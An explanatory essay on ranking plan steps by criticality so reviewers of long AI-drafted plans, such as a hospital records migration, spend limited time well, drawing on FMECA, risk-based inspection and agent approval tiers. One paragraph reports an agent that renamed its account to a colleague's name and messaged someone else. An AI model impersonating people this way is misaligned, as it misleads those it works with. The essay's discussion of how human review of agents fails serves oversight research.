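# Triaging review effort by step criticality in long plans

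## Why review becomes less reliable as plans grow longer

Plan review is the practice of checking a plan for mistakes before anyone acts on it, then approving, correcting or rejecting its steps. A *step* is one action or decision that can be examined separately, and a *flaw* is an error that was in a step before the review began. Longer plans are harder to review well because each added step is another place where the reviewer can miss a flaw, and the reviewer's time is limited. One answer is *triage*, which means ranking the steps by the harm to expect from a flaw in each and giving more review to those ranked higher. Engineers use similar methods for machinery. In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), they list how each part can fail and rank the failures. In risk-based inspection, they decide how often and how closely to inspect equipment based on the probability and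 consequence of its failure. People disagree about how well the idea carries over to long plans.

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose an action, observe the result and choose again, often over many steps with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents generate intermediate actions faster than their overseers can meaningfully review them, and that some of the resulting errors are costly or irreversible. The common safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switch these prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. Users who leave them on may tire and stop reading them. Asking the agent for its whole plan in advance lets the user review it before anything has happened,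 but doesn't make the plan any shorter.

### A plan with a thousand steps

Suppose an AI system draws up a 1,000-step plan to move a hospital's patient records from an old computer system to a new one. The steps include exporting tables, converting dates and drug codes, creating staff logins, and scheduling the night the wards switch over. The hospital can undo most steps, for example by rerunning a conversion or deleting a login. But a few are irreversible, such as erasing the old database near the end.

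Someone in the hospital has to review this plan in, say, 40 hours. The total reviewer time available for one plan is its *review budget*.

How likely is it that the plan comes out of review with no undetected flaw in it? Say that each step has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and that the reviewer misses 30% of the flaws that are there. Then each step carries a 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 chance of an undetected flaw, or 0.3%, and a 99.7% chance of being free of one. If the steps are independent of one another, these chances multiply. With *f* for the chance of a flaw, *m* for the chance of a miss and *n* for the number of steps:

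P(no undetected flaw) = (1 − *fm*)ⁿ = 0.997ⁿ

| Steps | Chance of no flaw, without review | Chance of no undetected flaw, after review | Undetected flaws to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 37% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% | 3 |

This fall in the chance of a clean plan is *length-driven decay*. The chance drops below one half at 231 steps. The reviewer in this calculation catches 70% of the flaws at every length, but longer plans start with more flaws. A plan of 1,000 steps starts with about ten, so catching seven leaves about three.

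The chance that a plan comes out of review without a flaw depends on the product *nfm*, so a plan ten times as long needs a planner who makes a tenth as many flaws per step or a reviewer with a tenth of the miss rate. For the hospital's plan to have the same 74% chance as a 100-step plan, the miss rate would have to fall from 30% to 3%. For a 95% chance, it would have to fall to about one flaw in 200. The same arithmetic means that halving the miss rate roughly doubles the length of plan that a hospital can approve at a given level of confidence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar effect in AI systems that carry out long tasks. When step accuracy is already high, a small further gain greatly increases the length of task that a system can finish.

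The 1% is a round number chosen for illustration, but the 30% has some support from other kinds of checking. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, Drury and colleagues put the error rate of most visual inspection tasks at 20% to 30%, a range that goes back to research from 1975. At 20%, the hospital's plan would have a 13.5% chance of being clean, which is still low but better than the 5% chance at 30%. Inspecting machine parts is a different job from reading plans, though, so 30% is only a reasonable guess.

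### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that flaws are independent, that all steps are equally likely to contain one, and that the reviewer's attention is constant. None of these assumptions is quite true, and they do not all bias the result in the same direction.

The first assumption is that steps are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for an agent carrying out a task without review. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent's chance of a faultless run falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper calls the formula only a baseline. Dependence between steps can push the true figure well above or below it, and an agent that notices an error may recover. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent calls to other software. Multiplying the pass rates of the separate segments predicted that agents would complete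 41.4% of the 20-segment chains, but they completed 74.4%. Part of the gap arose because the grading did not recheck every intermediate result, and the test covers how agents carry out work, not how people review it. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the 5% figure as a forecast.

Flaws in a plan are likely to cluster because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. For example, the AI system might misread how the old database stores dates and repeat the mistake in ten steps. If all the flaws came in such groups of ten, and the reviewer either spotted a whole group or missed it, the 1,000 steps would behave like 100, and the chance of a clean plan would be 74% again. The hospital should still expect an average of three undetected flaws per plan, because fewer plans would contain any, but each of those would contain at least ten.

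Misses can also be dependent, which can limit the benefit of adding a second reviewer. Two reviewers who each independently miss 30% of flaws will both miss only 9%, which would lift the hospital's plan from 5% to 41%. If they miss the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing. This may be a problem when the reviewers are copies of one AI model. *LEAD* (2026), which studies how models fail on long puzzles, reports that majority voting over repeated attempts did not help at the hardest steps because the model kept making the same error there.

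*LEAD* also bears on the assumption that every step is equally likely to be flawed. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini stayed at or below 8% on every step. In Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, most steps had an error rate near zero while a few exceeded 50%. Suppose the hospital's plan looks like the second puzzle, and ten of its steps have a 50% chance of a flaw while the other 990 have about 0.5%, so that the average is still 1%. Although the chance of a clean plan would only fall from 5% to 4.4%, those ten steps would account for half of the expected flaws. A reviewer who knew which ten they were, and got them all right, would raise the chance of a clean plan to 22%. But the hard steps in *LEAD* often differed from one model to another, so experience with one planner may not show a reviewer where to look in the next one's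 plans.

Of the formula's assumptions, constant attention is the most likely to make it too optimistic. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. If a reviewer's miss rate rose from 12% to 30% in the same way, the chance that the hospital's plan was free of errors after review would fall from 30% to 5%.

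Studies of visual search have firmly established that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates that rise from 10% to between 30% and 40%, or higher, when experimenters change only how often a target appears. Observers see about as well as before, but they require more evidence before they call something a target. An AI planner that makes fewer mistakes may therefore lead its reviewer to miss a larger share of those that remain, which would offset part of the gain. It is uncertain whether the effect is as strong in plan review. In some of the tasks the paper discusses, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and a plan reviewer may wait months to find out.

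A fixed review budget also leaves less time for each step as a plan grows. Forty hours allows 24 minutes per step in a 100-step plan, but only 2.4 minutes in a 1,000-step plan. See and colleagues note that too little inspection time leads to missed defects, and too much leads to false alarms. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an older trade-press article from AgileConnection, reports that software reviewers found far fewer defects per line once they had more than 200 lines to review. This is weak evidence, because the figure doesn't show how many defects were there to find. If cutting the time per step from 24 minutes to 2.4 raised the miss rate from 30% to 50%, the chance of a clean plan would fall from 5% to 0.7%.

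The 5% figure could be too low if flaws cluster, or too high if reviewers pay less attention to each step as the plan grows. In either case, adding a step cannot raise the chance that all the steps are clean unless it somehow improves the review of the others.

### Which flaws matter

However, "no undetected flaw" is a harsh standard, because a misspelt login fails it just as erasing the wrong database does. A hospital cares about harm, and measuring harm requires more than checking whether a flaw exists.

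*Severity* is the size of the harm if a flaw in a step takes effect. *Criticality* is the chance of a flaw, times the chance that the flaw does harm, times the severity. Two steps of the hospital's plan show why the difference matters. One copies all the records to the new system. The other converts the codes for patients' drug allergies. The numbers are again invented:

| | Copy all records | Convert allergy codes |
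|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that the flaw does harm | 0.1% | 40% |
| Severity | $20 million | $5 million |
| Criticality | $1,000 | $20,000 |

A reviewer who ranked the steps by severity alone, or by likelihood of a flaw alone, would put the copying first, but the allergy-code conversion should rank above it by a factor of 20. The middle row shows why. The step after the copying compares the two sets of records and halts the move if they differ, whereas nothing checks the allergy codes until a doctor relies on one. The hospital can rerun the conversion at any time, but it cannot take back a drug that a nurse has already given.

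A *critical step* is one in which an undetected flaw could cause harm above a stated threshold. If the threshold is $1 million, both of these steps are critical, and so is erasing the old database. The copying is then a critical step with low criticality, because criticality depends on how likely the harm is as well as how severe it could be, while whether a step is critical depends only on severity.

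Triage uses these rankings to divide the review time. Suppose the reviewer spends half of the 40 hours on the 20 most critical steps, at an hour each, and the other half on the remaining 980, at a little over a minute each. If the miss rate falls to 3% in the top 20 and rises to 40% elsewhere, the chance that the top 20 contain no undetected flaw rises from 94% to more than 99%, but the chance that the whole plan contains none falls from 5% to 2%. Whether this division is better depends on how much of the possible harm would come from those 20 steps.

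Triage by step criticality also depends on whether harm belongs to single steps. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague over the company chat where some code was located. It changed the name on its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and then waited through 81 turns for a reply that never came. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, which would make for a short review list, but Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to how the steps connected. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it.

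There are three main positions on what the hospital's reviewer should do. The first is to concentrate on the critical steps, on the view that a few steps carry most of the possible harm. The second is to review every step, because one that looks harmless may cause the harm. The third is to rank the steps and put most of the effort into the highest-ranked ones, while still giving the rest some review.

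## The case for concentrating review on critical steps

The first position is that a reviewer should spend all their effort on the steps where a flaw could do serious harm, and let the rest through unread. This sounds reckless for a hospital, so the case for it needs to show when it would be worthwhile.

Suppose the reviewer gives all 40 hours to the 20 most critical steps, at two hours each. In the earlier example one hour per step brought the miss rate down to 3%. Assume that the second hour adds nothing, and that every flaw in the other 980 steps gets through. If *s* is the share of the plan's total criticality that sits in the top 20 steps, the share of the expected harm that remains after review is:

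0.03*s* + (1 − *s*)

An even review of all 1,000 steps leaves 30% of the expected harm, because the reviewer misses 30% of the flaws wherever they occur. Concentrating the review on the top 20 steps leaves about 13% of the harm if those steps carry 90% of the criticality, but more than half if they carry only 50%. The two approaches are equal when the top 20 steps carry about 72% of the criticality, and below that share an even review is better.

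Concentrating review on critical steps makes sense only if a few steps account for most of the potential harm and the reviewer can identify them beforehand. The harm may be concentrated in one plan and spread out in another, so the hospital would have to estimate this for its own plan. Engineers have ranked machine parts by criticality since the 1940s, which is a precedent for identifying critical steps in advance.

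### From munitions to Apollo

The US military published its first procedure for failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) in 1949, to make munitions more reliable. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) dates failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the part of the method that comes before the criticality ranking, to the same year, but finds that the literature is inconsistent about both the year and the organisation. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (Reliability Analysis Center, 1993), a guide from a US defence information centre, credits NASA instead, which is hard to reconcile with a military procedure from 1949.

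NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave engineers on the Apollo programme guidelines for finding the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. The engineers also had a policy that no single failure should cause the loss of the crew, so they had to search for such failures whatever the reliability figures were. SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967) required an up-to-date FMECA to be a major consideration in design reviews, inspections and certifications. Reviewers were therefore using criticality rankings to guide their work from quite early on.

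Most later guides follow the version in the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A. The department cancelled it in 1998 without a replacement, but military contracts still sometimes require it. Richard Harpster, a critic of several FMEA standards, claims in a comment on Barsalou's article that the department dropped it because it was ineffective. The cancellation notice, as Harpster quotes it, doesn't give that reason and only refers users to other documents.

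### How an analyst ranks a failure

The analyst starts by listing what each part of a system is for and the ways it could fail, called *failure modes*. For example, the pressure relief valve on an air compressor, which lets air out when the pressure gets too high, could stick shut, open too early or leak. The Department of Defense gives analysts a list of typical conditions to check for every part, such as operating too early, failing to operate when needed, failing to stop, and producing less output than it should.

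Next the analyst traces the effect upwards, from the part to the assembly around it and then to the whole system. A leaking valve wastes air. A valve stuck shut has no effect until something else raises the pressure, and then the tank may burst. Analysts using FMECA normally assume that each failure is the only one in the system, and on that assumption the stuck valve is harmless. The Department of Defense therefore makes an exception for failures that nobody would notice, and requires the analyst to also work out what a second failure would do in combination with the hidden one.

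The analyst then puts the failure mode in one of four severity categories, going by the worst that could happen:

| Category | Name | Worst potential consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | Catastrophic | Death, or loss of the aircraft, ship or other weapon system |
| II | Critical | Severe injury, or major damage that loses the mission |
| III | Marginal | Minor injury, or minor damage that delays or degrades the mission |
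| IV | Minor | Unscheduled maintenance or repair |

The ranking combines severity with probability. Analysts who have no failure data sort the failure modes into five probability levels, from A (frequent) to E (extremely unlikely). They plot each one on a *criticality matrix*, a grid with severity on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. Failures in the top right-hand corner are both likely and catastrophic, so they need attention first.

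The Reliability Analysis Center calls the definitions of the five levels incorrect. Level C, for example, covers failure modes that make up between 1% and 10% of the overall probability that the part fails, but the Center points out that an analyst who has no failure data doesn't know that overall probability. It tells analysts to treat the definitions as a reference and set their own levels for each system.

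### The criticality number

Analysts who do have failure data can calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

Cm = β × α × λp × t

- λp is the *part failure rate*, or how often the part fails in any way at all, usually per million hours.
- t is the time for which the part operates during the mission, in hours or in operating cycles.
- α is the *failure mode ratio*, the share of the part's failures that take this particular form. (It has nothing to do with the tail index of a power law, which also goes by α.)
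- β is the chance that the failure mode, once it happens, leads to an effect of the stated severity.

Suppose the relief valve fails twice per million hours and the compressor runs for 10 hours. The valve then has a 20 in a million chance of failing during the run. If it sticks shut in 30% of its failures (α = 0.3), the chance of it sticking shut during the run is 6 in a million. If the tank bursts in half of those cases (β = 0.5), the criticality number is 3 in a million.

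Of the four quantities, β depends most on the analyst's opinion. The Department of Defense offers only rough guidance: 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable one, up to 0.1 for a possible one, and 0 for no effect. According to the Reliability Analysis Center, analysts often make the mistake of considering only the worst effect. In its example, a train whose brakes lock skids to a halt nine times in ten and derails one time in ten. If the brakes fail at a rate of 0.01 per million hours, half of those failures are locked brakes, and the run lasts 20 hours, the criticality number is 1 in 100 million for the derailment and 9 in 100 million for the skid. Recording only the derailment leaves out the more likely effect, while treating every locked brake as a derailment overstates the risk of derailment tenfold.

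The formula doesn't include severity. Analysts instead keep a separate total for each severity category, so that failures as different as a burst tank and a leaky seal are never added together. Criticality as defined for the hospital's plan includes severity by multiplying by the harm in dollars. This gives the reviewer a convenient single list, but someone has to assign a dollar value to a patient's death.

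### The same sum for a step in a plan

For the hospital's allergy-code conversion, the 1% chance of a flaw takes the place of λp × t. The failure modes are the ways in which the conversion could go wrong. These figures are invented too:

| What the flaw does | α | β | Chance of harm (1% × α × β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops some patients' allergy codes | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28% |
| Turns a code into the wrong drug | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12% |
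| Shows a code in an odd format | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.40% |

At $5 million per incident, a 0.4% chance of harm gives a criticality of $20,000, the same as before. The breakdown also helps the reviewer decide how to use the review time. Dropped codes account for 70% of the danger, so the reviewer can look for them specifically, for instance by checking that the plan counts the patients with allergies before and after the conversion. The Reliability Analysis Center prefers to plot individual failure modes on the matrix for a similar reason. If a part stands out because several of its failure modes add up, the designer still doesn't know which one to fix.

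An obvious objection to applying this to plans is that nobody has tables of λp and α for the steps of, say, a hospital's data migration. Engineers can look these values up for parts. The Reliability Analysis Center reports, for example, that 57% of failures in one type of transistor are excessive leakage between two of its terminals, and 9% are an open circuit. The Department of Defense excluded software from the standard. *LEAD* suggests that even records of one AI planner's mistakes might not apply to the next.

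One reply is that the engineers' numbers are less certain than they look. β is always a judgement, and so is α when there are no records. The Department of Defense therefore warns that criticality numbers rest on subjective judgements and that analysts should use them only as indicators of relative priority. A reviewer with 40 hours needs only relative priority, which some kinds of error barely affect. The order of the steps stays the same if the hospital overestimates every flaw rate tenfold, but it may be worthless if the hospital overestimates some rates tenfold and underestimates others. The usefulness of the ranking thus depends largely on whether two people who rank the same plan would come up with similar lists.

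### Ranking uses up review time

Ranking the steps also uses part of the 40 hours. At one minute per step, the reviewer would spend nearly 17 hours ranking 1,000 steps before examining any of them properly.

Engineers deal with this by analysing a system's main functions first and going into detail only where it matters. The Department of Defense advises against taking the analysis below the level needed to identify critical items, unless maintenance planning requires it. Suppose the hospital's plan has 20 phases of 50 steps each. Assessing each phase for ten minutes takes 200 minutes. If four of the phases could cause serious harm, spending a minute on each of their 200 steps takes another 200 minutes. The ranking is then done in under seven hours, which leaves 33 hours for the review itself. However, if a phase is wrongly judged to be low-risk, none of its 50 steps are assessed individually.

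A rough ranking that arrives in time may also be more useful than a careful one that arrives late. The Department of Defense said that probably the greatest criticism of FMECA was its limited use in improving designs. It blamed this mainly on analyses that came too late or were done in isolation from the designers. A hospital that finishes its ranking the night before the wards switch over could easily have the same problem.

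### Severe failures that are unlikely

Ranking failures by criticality alone places some severe but improbable ones low on the list. The Department of Defense therefore requires separate lists that ignore probability. Contractors must list every failure mode in Categories I and II, however small its criticality number, and every *single failure point*, meaning an item with no backup whose failure would bring down the system. For each entry, they describe the design features, tests and inspections that make the failure unlikely or would catch it, and explain why they haven't eliminated it. The Space Shuttle programme also kept a critical items list. McDonnell Douglas' *Independent Orbiter Assessment*, which began in 1986, scrutinised the list's ground rules.

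In the hospital's plan, copying all the records would go on such a list despite its low criticality. The reviewer would have to write down that a serious loss is so unlikely because the two sets of records are compared afterwards. Somebody then has a chance to see if that reasoning is wrong. For example, if the comparison only counts the records, it won't detect that two patients' records have been swapped.

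The case for concentrating review on critical steps is easier to defend than it first appears because it doesn't depend entirely on a product of three uncertain numbers. A step gets on the list if a flaw in it could do enough harm, though this makes the list longer. If the hospital sets the threshold at $1 million of harm, it might find 20 critical steps or 200, and with 200 the review time for each would fall from two hours to 12 minutes.

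### Multiplying scores

Many companies use a simpler ranking. In the car industry, engineers often calculate a *risk priority number*, or RPN. A team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect in advance, then multiplies the three scores to get an RPN of up to 1,000. *RPNs*, a help page from the software maker PTC, tells users to sort failure modes from highest to lowest RPN so that the highest get immediate attention.

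Suppose one flaw in the hospital's plan scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection. Its risk priority number (RPN) is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A second flaw scores 4 on all three, so its RPN is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A reviewer who ranks flaws by RPN will check the second flaw before the first, even though the first could kill a patient and the second might only delay a few appointments.

The RPN is no reason to trust that order, although the order might be right in a particular case, because the first flaw is also rarer and easier to detect. The scores are *ordinal*, which means that they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. Suppose that each extra point on any of the scales doubles the risk. The scores should then be added, because each point is one more doubling. The first flaw has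 14 points and the second has 12, so the first is four times as risky, but the RPN ranks it lower.

The RPN has other oddities. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible, since the rest are not products of three scores. A one-point change also matters proportionally more at the low end of the scale. Raising the detection score from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN, whereas raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%. A reviewer who is unsure between neighbouring scores could therefore move a step far up or down the list.

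Specialists have criticized the risk priority number (RPN) for decades. In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005), Bowles acknowledges that the method is well documented and easy to apply but calls it "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), Wheeler similarly criticizes companies' use of the RPN to decide which problem to work on. Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues, in *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024), include the use of ordinal ranks as quantities among the weaknesses of FMEA.

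One response is to keep the scores but stop multiplying them. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks failures directly from a design team's qualitative ratings, without arbitrarily converting them into numbers. The car industry did something comparable in 2019, when its American and German trade bodies, the AIAG and the VDA, published a joint handbook. Barsalou considers the handbook the biggest change in decades. It replaces the RPN with *action priorities*. The team looks up its three scores in a table, which gives the failure mode a high, medium or low priority.

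A table avoids the arithmetic mistake because the people who write it can decide each combination separately, but the result still depends on their judgement. Three levels are also too coarse for a reviewer with a thousand steps. If 150 of them are rated high, the table doesn't show which 20 to review first. The change is also incomplete and disputed. HBK's *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA* still describes RPNs as a commonly used method, alongside action priorities and a simpler product of severity and occurrence. Harpster, in his comment on Barsalou's article, argues that the handbook merely adopted a flawed German method.

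The objection to multiplying scores doesn't apply to FMECA's own formula, which multiplies probabilities, a valid operation. A plan reviewer who can estimate a failure's probability at about 1% and its cost at about $5 million should multiply those estimates without first converting them to scores such as 3 and 8.

A criticality matrix loses information in a related way, because it doesn't distinguish between items in the same cell. Suppose a hospital's matrix has one probability level running from 1% to 10%, and the boundary between Category III and the more severe Category II is a loss of $200,000. One flaw has a 9% chance of causing a $190,000 loss, and another has a 1.1% chance of causing a $210,000 loss. These boundaries put both flaws at the same probability level but the second in the more severe category, so the matrix ranks it higher. Yet its expected loss is about $2,300, while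 the other flaw's is about $17,100, roughly seven times as much.

Ranking errors are worst for steps close to a boundary. A flaw that is both a hundred times more likely than another and far more severe will rank above it under almost any scheme. The case for concentrating review is therefore strongest when the dangerous steps are much more critical than the rest. When criticality declines gradually, the reviewer can't say with much confidence which step is 20th and which is 60th.

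### Deciding when to inspect

Refineries and chemical plants have the same problem in another form. A large plant has more vessels and pipes than its inspectors can open every year, and the walls of many of them are slowly corroding. The American Petroleum Institute publishes two guides to risk-based inspection. API 580 describes what an inspection programme should contain, and API 581 gives a method of calculating the risk. For each piece of equipment, an engineer first estimates how likely it is to leak in a year:

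chance of a leak = generic failure frequency × damage factor × management factor

The *generic failure frequency* is the industry average for that type of equipment. The *damage factor* adjusts it for the corrosion or cracking in this item and for how thoroughly inspectors have examined it. The *management factor* adjusts it for how well the plant runs its safety procedures. The engineer then multiplies the adjusted frequency by the *consequence area*, the area within which a leak would injure people or damage equipment.

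Suppose, using invented figures, that a vessel has a generic failure frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year, a damage factor of 20, a management factor of 1 and a consequence area of 5,000 square metres. The risk is 0.00003 × 20 × 1 × 5,000 = 3 square metres per year. If the plant's limit is 5, the vessel is acceptable for now. As the wall thins, the damage factor rises, and the risk reaches the limit when the factor is about 33. The engineer estimates when that will happen and schedules an inspection before then. A second vessel with the same corrosion but a consequence area of 500 square metres wouldn't reach the limit until its damage factor was about 333. Inspectors would return to the first vessel much sooner, although the two are equally likely to leak.

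An inspection replaces a guess about the corrosion with a measurement. If the wall is thicker than the engineer feared, the damage factor falls without any repair, and the next inspection can wait. A plan reviewer could work the same way. If an hour on the first few critical steps shows that the planner understood the old database well, the estimated chance of a flaw in related steps should fall, and the reviewer can spend the remaining time on other critical steps. If the reviewer instead finds a misread date format, every step that handles dates should move up the list.

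The generic failure frequency averages over plants that differ in age, materials and upkeep, so any one plant's true rate could be well above or below it. This doesn't affect the ranking of vessels of the same type, because the same number multiplies all of them. It does matter when an engineer compares a pump with a pipe or uses the result to set a date. If the true frequency were twice the generic one, the first vessel's risk would be 6, already over the limit. A plant with good records can use its own failure rate instead, but serious leaks are rare, so it may have very few to count.

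Hospitals have less to work with than refineries, since nobody has collected even an average flaw rate for the steps of a migration plan, but they could still borrow the idea of a limit. They could review every step whose criticality exceeds, for example, $5,000. The list would then be longer for more dangerous plans, and reviewers could see when 40 hours is not enough to cover it. A fixed list of the top 20 steps wouldn't reveal this, and its cutoff is arbitrary because the 21st step may be nearly as dangerous.

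### Approval tiers for AI agents

The makers of AI agents have reached a similar conclusion, mostly without quantifying it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a meeting that May, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government safety institutes. In a companion report on agents, the contributors accept that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and they want human decisions at defined points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action".

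Singapore's IMDA, the government body that oversees digital technology there, gives four concrete triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. Microsoft likewise argued, in its response to a US government consultation, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. The hope is that people will read the approval prompts if there are fewer of them.

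OpenAI built three tiers of safeguards into Operator, its 2025 agent for using websites. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it had a "watch mode" that required the user's active supervision. It declined some high-risk tasks altogether. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build their own agents, has two tiers of human involvement. In one, the user approves or rejects the proposed action. In the other, the agent hands back control so that a person can change the action's details or add information before it goes ahead.

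These tiers depend mainly on the kind of action the agent is about to take, which makes them easy to apply. A developer can decide in advance that payments and deletions need approval, without knowing the plan or estimating β. But the tiers leave out the chance that the action is wrong, which is half of what FMECA measures. An agent that has deleted the right file a thousand times triggers the same approval prompt as one that has never done it before. The Singapore Consensus partly allows for this with *graduated autonomy*, under which people relax the approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. However, this adjusts for the agent's overall record, which could be good even if the agent does poorly on the few steps that matter most.

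In the hospital's plan, review tiers based on reversibility would correctly stop the agent before it erased the old database. But they might well let it convert the allergy codes without asking, because anyone can run the conversion again. If the conversion was wrong, the hospital would find out only when a patient had a reaction.

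## The case that no step can be set aside

Some people want a reviewer to check every step because two steps that are harmless alone can be disastrous together. A list that scores steps one at a time may put both near the bottom.

### A backup and an erasure

Suppose the hospital adds a step early in its plan that backs up the old database. Erasing the database is then reversible, at least in theory. If the erasure deletes scanned letters that nobody has moved yet, staff can restore them from the backup. If the backup is unreadable but staff have already moved everything the hospital needs, the erasure does no harm. The hospital loses the letters for good only if both steps are flawed.

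A reviewer who scores steps one at a time asks what would happen if one step were flawed and the rest of the plan worked. For both steps, not much would happen, so each gets a criticality of zero. But if each has a 1% chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If losing the letters would cost $20 million, the expected loss is $2,000. The reviewer's list omits this loss, even though it is twice the criticality of copying all the records.

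Write H for the harm that a set of flaws would do. Then:

H(backup) = 0, H(erasure) = 0, H(backup and erasure) = $20 million

A reviewer cannot work out the third value from a ranking based on the first two, however careful the estimates, because no entry includes harm that requires two or more flaws. FMECA has the same gap, except for failures that nobody would notice. An unreadable backup is such a failure, so an analyst who follows the rules should consider it together with the erasure, provided they realise it would go unnoticed.

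Three groups of safety researchers have made versions of this argument. They were writing about reactors, organisations and spacecraft, so some of their points apply to plans better than others.

### Layers of protection

*Defence in depth* protects a plant with several successive layers, so that its safety never depends on any single one. In 1967 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission described three layers for nuclear reactors: building the plant well enough that accidents rarely start, keeping any that do start from growing, and confining the radioactive material if they grow anyway.

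*The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, a 1999 letter from the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes two views of what the layers of defense are for. The terms for these views come from an attached paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers. On the *structuralist* view, the layers are the foundation of safety. Engineers and regulators arrive at them by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" On this view, a reactor must have a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely it is that anyone will need them.

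The *rationalist* view is based on calculation. The regulator sets a numerical limit on risk, engineers calculate whether the plant meets it, and they add layers to make up for whatever the calculation leaves uncertain. The committee's example uses a limit of one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 reactor-years. A reactor whose core melted less often than that would meet the limit even without a containment building. A rationalist could in principle accept such a reactor, but a structuralist could not.

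At the hospital, a structuralist would review the backup whatever its criticality, because it is the safeguard if the erasure goes wrong. The same goes for the step that compares the two sets of records after the copying. The copying has low criticality only because of that comparison, so a reviewer who skips both the copying and the comparison is relying on a safeguard that nobody has checked.

The structuralist approach has a mixed record. Sorensen and his co-authors grant that it served the industry well for safety, but say it sometimes led to excessive regulation. Its layer-by-layer reasoning also missed some significant accident sequences, which analysts found only when they modelled the reactor as a single system and calculated its risks. That is awkward for anyone who cites defence in depth as an argument against ranking. The committee was also worried about "seemingly arbitrary appeals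 to defense in depth" that had held up sensible changes to the rules.

The committee also described a case in which a rationalist would add layers. Fire risk assessments at the time relied on subjective estimates of how many fires would be large enough to damage important cables, and they left out the effects of smoke. The committee thought regulators might have to require smoke barriers because nobody could calculate how much risk the barriers would remove. A hospital could likewise read in full any phase of its plan for which the reviewer has no basis for an estimate.

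Even a strict structuralist doesn't have to read all 1,000 steps. The view applies only to layers, meaning steps that back up other steps, and most steps in the plan, such as creating a staff login, don't back up anything.

### Small failures that interact

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it as a book in 1984. That accident required four failures, any one of which the operators could easily have handled by itself. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow argues that two design features make accidents of this kind inevitable in some systems.

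Perrow calls accidents "normal" in systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*, meaning that they may be rare but no amount of care will rule them out. In a complex system, parts share components and feed back on each other, so small failures can combine in ways that no designer expected. An assembly line is the opposite, because a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A tightly coupled system has little slack. Operators can't pause it, change the order of work or substitute one part for another, so a failure spreads before they understand it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple.

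Perrow counts hospitals among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a note on the updated 1999 edition of his *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency adds that many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. A plan for moving a hospital's records is probably less tightly coupled than the hospital itself. For most of the plan, staff could stop for a week between phases to sort out a problem. They can't do that on the night the wards switch over, because patients need treatment in the morning. Perrow's theory is therefore a better reason to read every step of that night's work than every step of the work in the months before it.

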